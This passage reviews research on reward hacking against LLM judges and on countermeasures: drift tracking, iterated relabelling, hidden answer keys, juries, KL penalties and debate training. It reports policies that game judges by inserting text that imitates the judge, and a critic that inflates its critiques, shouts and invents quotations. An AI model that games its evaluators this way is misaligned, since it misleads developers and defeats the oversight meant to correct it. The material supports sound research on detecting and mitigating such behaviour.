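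The researchers also measured drift against human raters directly in these runs, which few studies do. When they trained policies on summaries, GPT-4's correlation with the humans fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and Llama's fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The correlation tracker flagged the drift at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama. Across all conditions, the median warning came three checkpoints before people began to prefer the other model's responses.

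Akter and colleagues report an overall precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%, but these equal the figures for GPT-4 on summaries, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Averaged over all eight, precision is 72% and recall is 76%, so more than a quarter of the alarms were false and the system missed about a quarter of the real cases.

The layout test misses most cheating that doesn't depend on layout. Akter and colleagues collected 450 responses with confident inventions, flattery or made-up citations. The layout test alone caught 11–18% of them, the correlation tracker 67–71%, and the whole system 71–75%. Even so, removing the layout test hurt the system more than removing any other part. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.694 without the layout test and to 0.706 without the tracker. The researchers say the system needs no new human labels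 after an initial calibration, which seems inconsistent with using a tracker that compares the judge with humans.

A developer can also use the layout test to decide what to fix. When the system responded to an alarm by lowering the scores of layout-driven responses by 20%, switching judges or filtering the data, the trained model's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, and the judge's correlation with them stayed at 0.82.

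The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on games and simulated robots. These figures are not independent evidence for the stress test, because *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures, on the same number of labelled episodes, for six detectors that altered nothing.

### Fresh labels during training

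The most direct way to follow the curve during a run is to keep labelling new responses. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers adopted this early on because reward models trained on a weak policy's responses become unreliable at the high scores that a better policy earns. In each round, people rate the current policy's responses, and the developer retrains the reward model on those ratings before training the policy further.

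Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with small models. In place of human raters, a 7-billion-parameter reference reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, the reference score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended up below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers tried.

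Retraining worked best when it used the labels from all rounds and the policy restarted from its original version each time. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average reference score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. A developer who notices a collapse should therefore go back to an early checkpoint, since better labels may not repair the damaged policy.

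A prompted judge has no reward model to retrain, but the developer can use new disagreements between the judge and human raters to revise its instructions or rubric. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this. Fitting the instructions to a handful of cases is risky, since the judge whose prompt was tuned did much worse on a wider set of repositories. Labels also can't reveal errors that the judge and the raters share.

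### Why the best stopping point needs an outside reference

Stopping a run early is the simplest safeguard and would have prevented most of the declines in the reference score described so far, but it is hard to know when to stop. Suppose two developers train the same policy against the judge in the worked example and log the same rewards, responses and KL divergence. The first developer's users reject the responses that the judge scores at 1.2, so that run should stop at about 0.6 nats, but the second developer's users love them, so that run should continue. The developers can't distinguish the two cases using any metric computed from the policy and the judge, because the cases differ only in what people think of the responses.

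Some internal signals, such as the self-internalization gap, coincided with the peak in published runs, but Mahmoud and colleagues needed a panel of outside models to find this out. A developer who relies on such a signal is assuming that their run behaves like the published ones.

Human labels at each checkpoint are the obvious reference, but they are better for detecting a large drop in quality than for finding exactly where quality peaks. Distinguishing a checkpoint with 73% good responses from one with 75% takes about 7,500 independent labels for each. With a few hundred, a developer can notice a drop of 10 or 15 points and return to an earlier checkpoint. A stronger judge costs less than human labels, but it may share the training judge's weaknesses, as the gold judge did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

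When some prompts have known answers, the developer can hide those answers from the judge and use them only for checking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou did this with grade-school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy, measured against the hidden answers, stayed at about 20%.

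Zhou also worked out how large this gap can get. If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between the judge's pass rate and a is

(1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected).

The gap between the judge's approval rate and the policy's true accuracy, a, can't exceed 1 − a, so a mostly correct policy leaves little room for false approval. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason first, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The product of 1 − a and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, both measured before training, ranked the settings by how badly they went wrong. This early warning is easy to compute, but it assumes that the policy stays as accurate during training, and in Wang's experiments accuracy fell from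 33% to as low as 2%.

A hidden key only covers prompts with checkable answers. A policy may behave well on those and still exploit the judge on open-ended requests.

### Juries and judges that answer first

Several judges can be combined, as Thomas Coste and colleagues proposed for reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The policy earns either the models' average score or a more cautious figure such as the lowest. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Wolf and colleagues later found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score helped more when the reward models were larger, but only approached the results of retraining on all the labels.

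Ensembles help against errors that only one member makes. They do little against errors that all the members share, as Yue and Vance found when their jury of five rejected the same former capitals. Zhou tested the strictest kind of jury, which accepts an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accept it. Before any training, it accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers. After the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the jury accepted 55%, even though the policy had never trained on the other two judges' verdicts. When all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, each is more likely to accept a wrong answer that looks more plausible.

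In the same study, changing the order of the judge's steps helped far more. Zhou asked the judge to write down its own answer before using the policy's, and to accept only an exact match. This judge accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% for a judge told to recompute the answer while checking. When it supplied the reward, that share stayed at zero throughout training. A judge that works this way can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

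This was about 7% in Zhou's tests, because the judge could solve nearly all the problems. The method therefore suits tasks that the judge can do but the policy can't yet. It doesn't work for essays, which have no single answer to match, and it gets weaker as the policy becomes more capable than the judge.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the developer validated the judge. In reinforcement learning, it usually takes the form of a deduction from each response's reward:

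judge's score − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability).

How much the penalty prevents depends on its weight, β. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, at which a response that has become e²⁰⁰ times as likely loses only 0.02 points of reward. That barely restrains the policy, and their first-round policies did collapse after drifting that far. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a well-chosen penalty turned an unsafe run into a safe one. Liu and colleagues tried four weights, and their policies exploited the judge at all of them.

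Even with a KL penalty, exploitation of the judge's flaws can still spread if it adds little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, so choosing its weight, β, requires an outside reference, just as choosing when to stop training does.

### Debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers added an opponent to training. One player, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, writes a critique of her solution. A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample the judge eight times. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r. The same model plays both parts and learns from both, but only Alice's first response matters after training.

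The researchers made the judge weaker than the policy to imitate people or older models supervising a more capable one. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. For comparison, the team trained Alice alone against the same judge, and also against the answer key.

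They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With TP and TN for correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

MCC is harder to inflate than plain agreement. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 74 of them and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It agrees with the answer key 79% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.34.

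| Training reward | Peak validation accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy and the judge's MCC fall while the reward rises |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | accuracy holds near its peak, and MCC stays stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is only 2 points, and the statistics somewhat overstate its certainty because the researchers treated several answers to the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the gain, because the 72.6% is the best point on a curve that the team could see only because it had the answer key. A developer without the key would probably have trained past that point.

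When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert text that imitated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her answers contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, members of the team write that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in training counters it.

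Bob also learned to hack the judge. In early experiments with no limit on his visible text, his critiques grew longer and longer, he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The team contained this by setting a limit of 50 to 150 words and penalizing him for exceeding it. Even then, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that a flaw was catastrophic. Instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

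The 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors. Debate is also slower than ordinary training, because only half of each batch trains Alice's solutions and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

The judge failed sooner when the team weakened it further by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic alone then protected the judge less well, but letting Alice answer the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge. This extra turn didn't help the normal judge. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution in these runs, and the judge often believed him.

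Several simpler changes failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it score one at a time. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered the peak. A critic that didn't train along with Alice did no better than no critic.

The team also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that hacking sped up. The judge's reward carried over to unseen problems better than the answer key's did, probably because a trick that fools the judge works on any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that errors spread when they are tied to a feature that is recognizable across questions, so a small set of exploitable prompts could cause damage well beyond those prompts.

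All of these results come from competition mathematics with checkable answers. When answers can't be checked, a persuasive critic may be much harder to tell from a correct one, and nobody has yet shown that debate keeps a judge reliable on such tasks.
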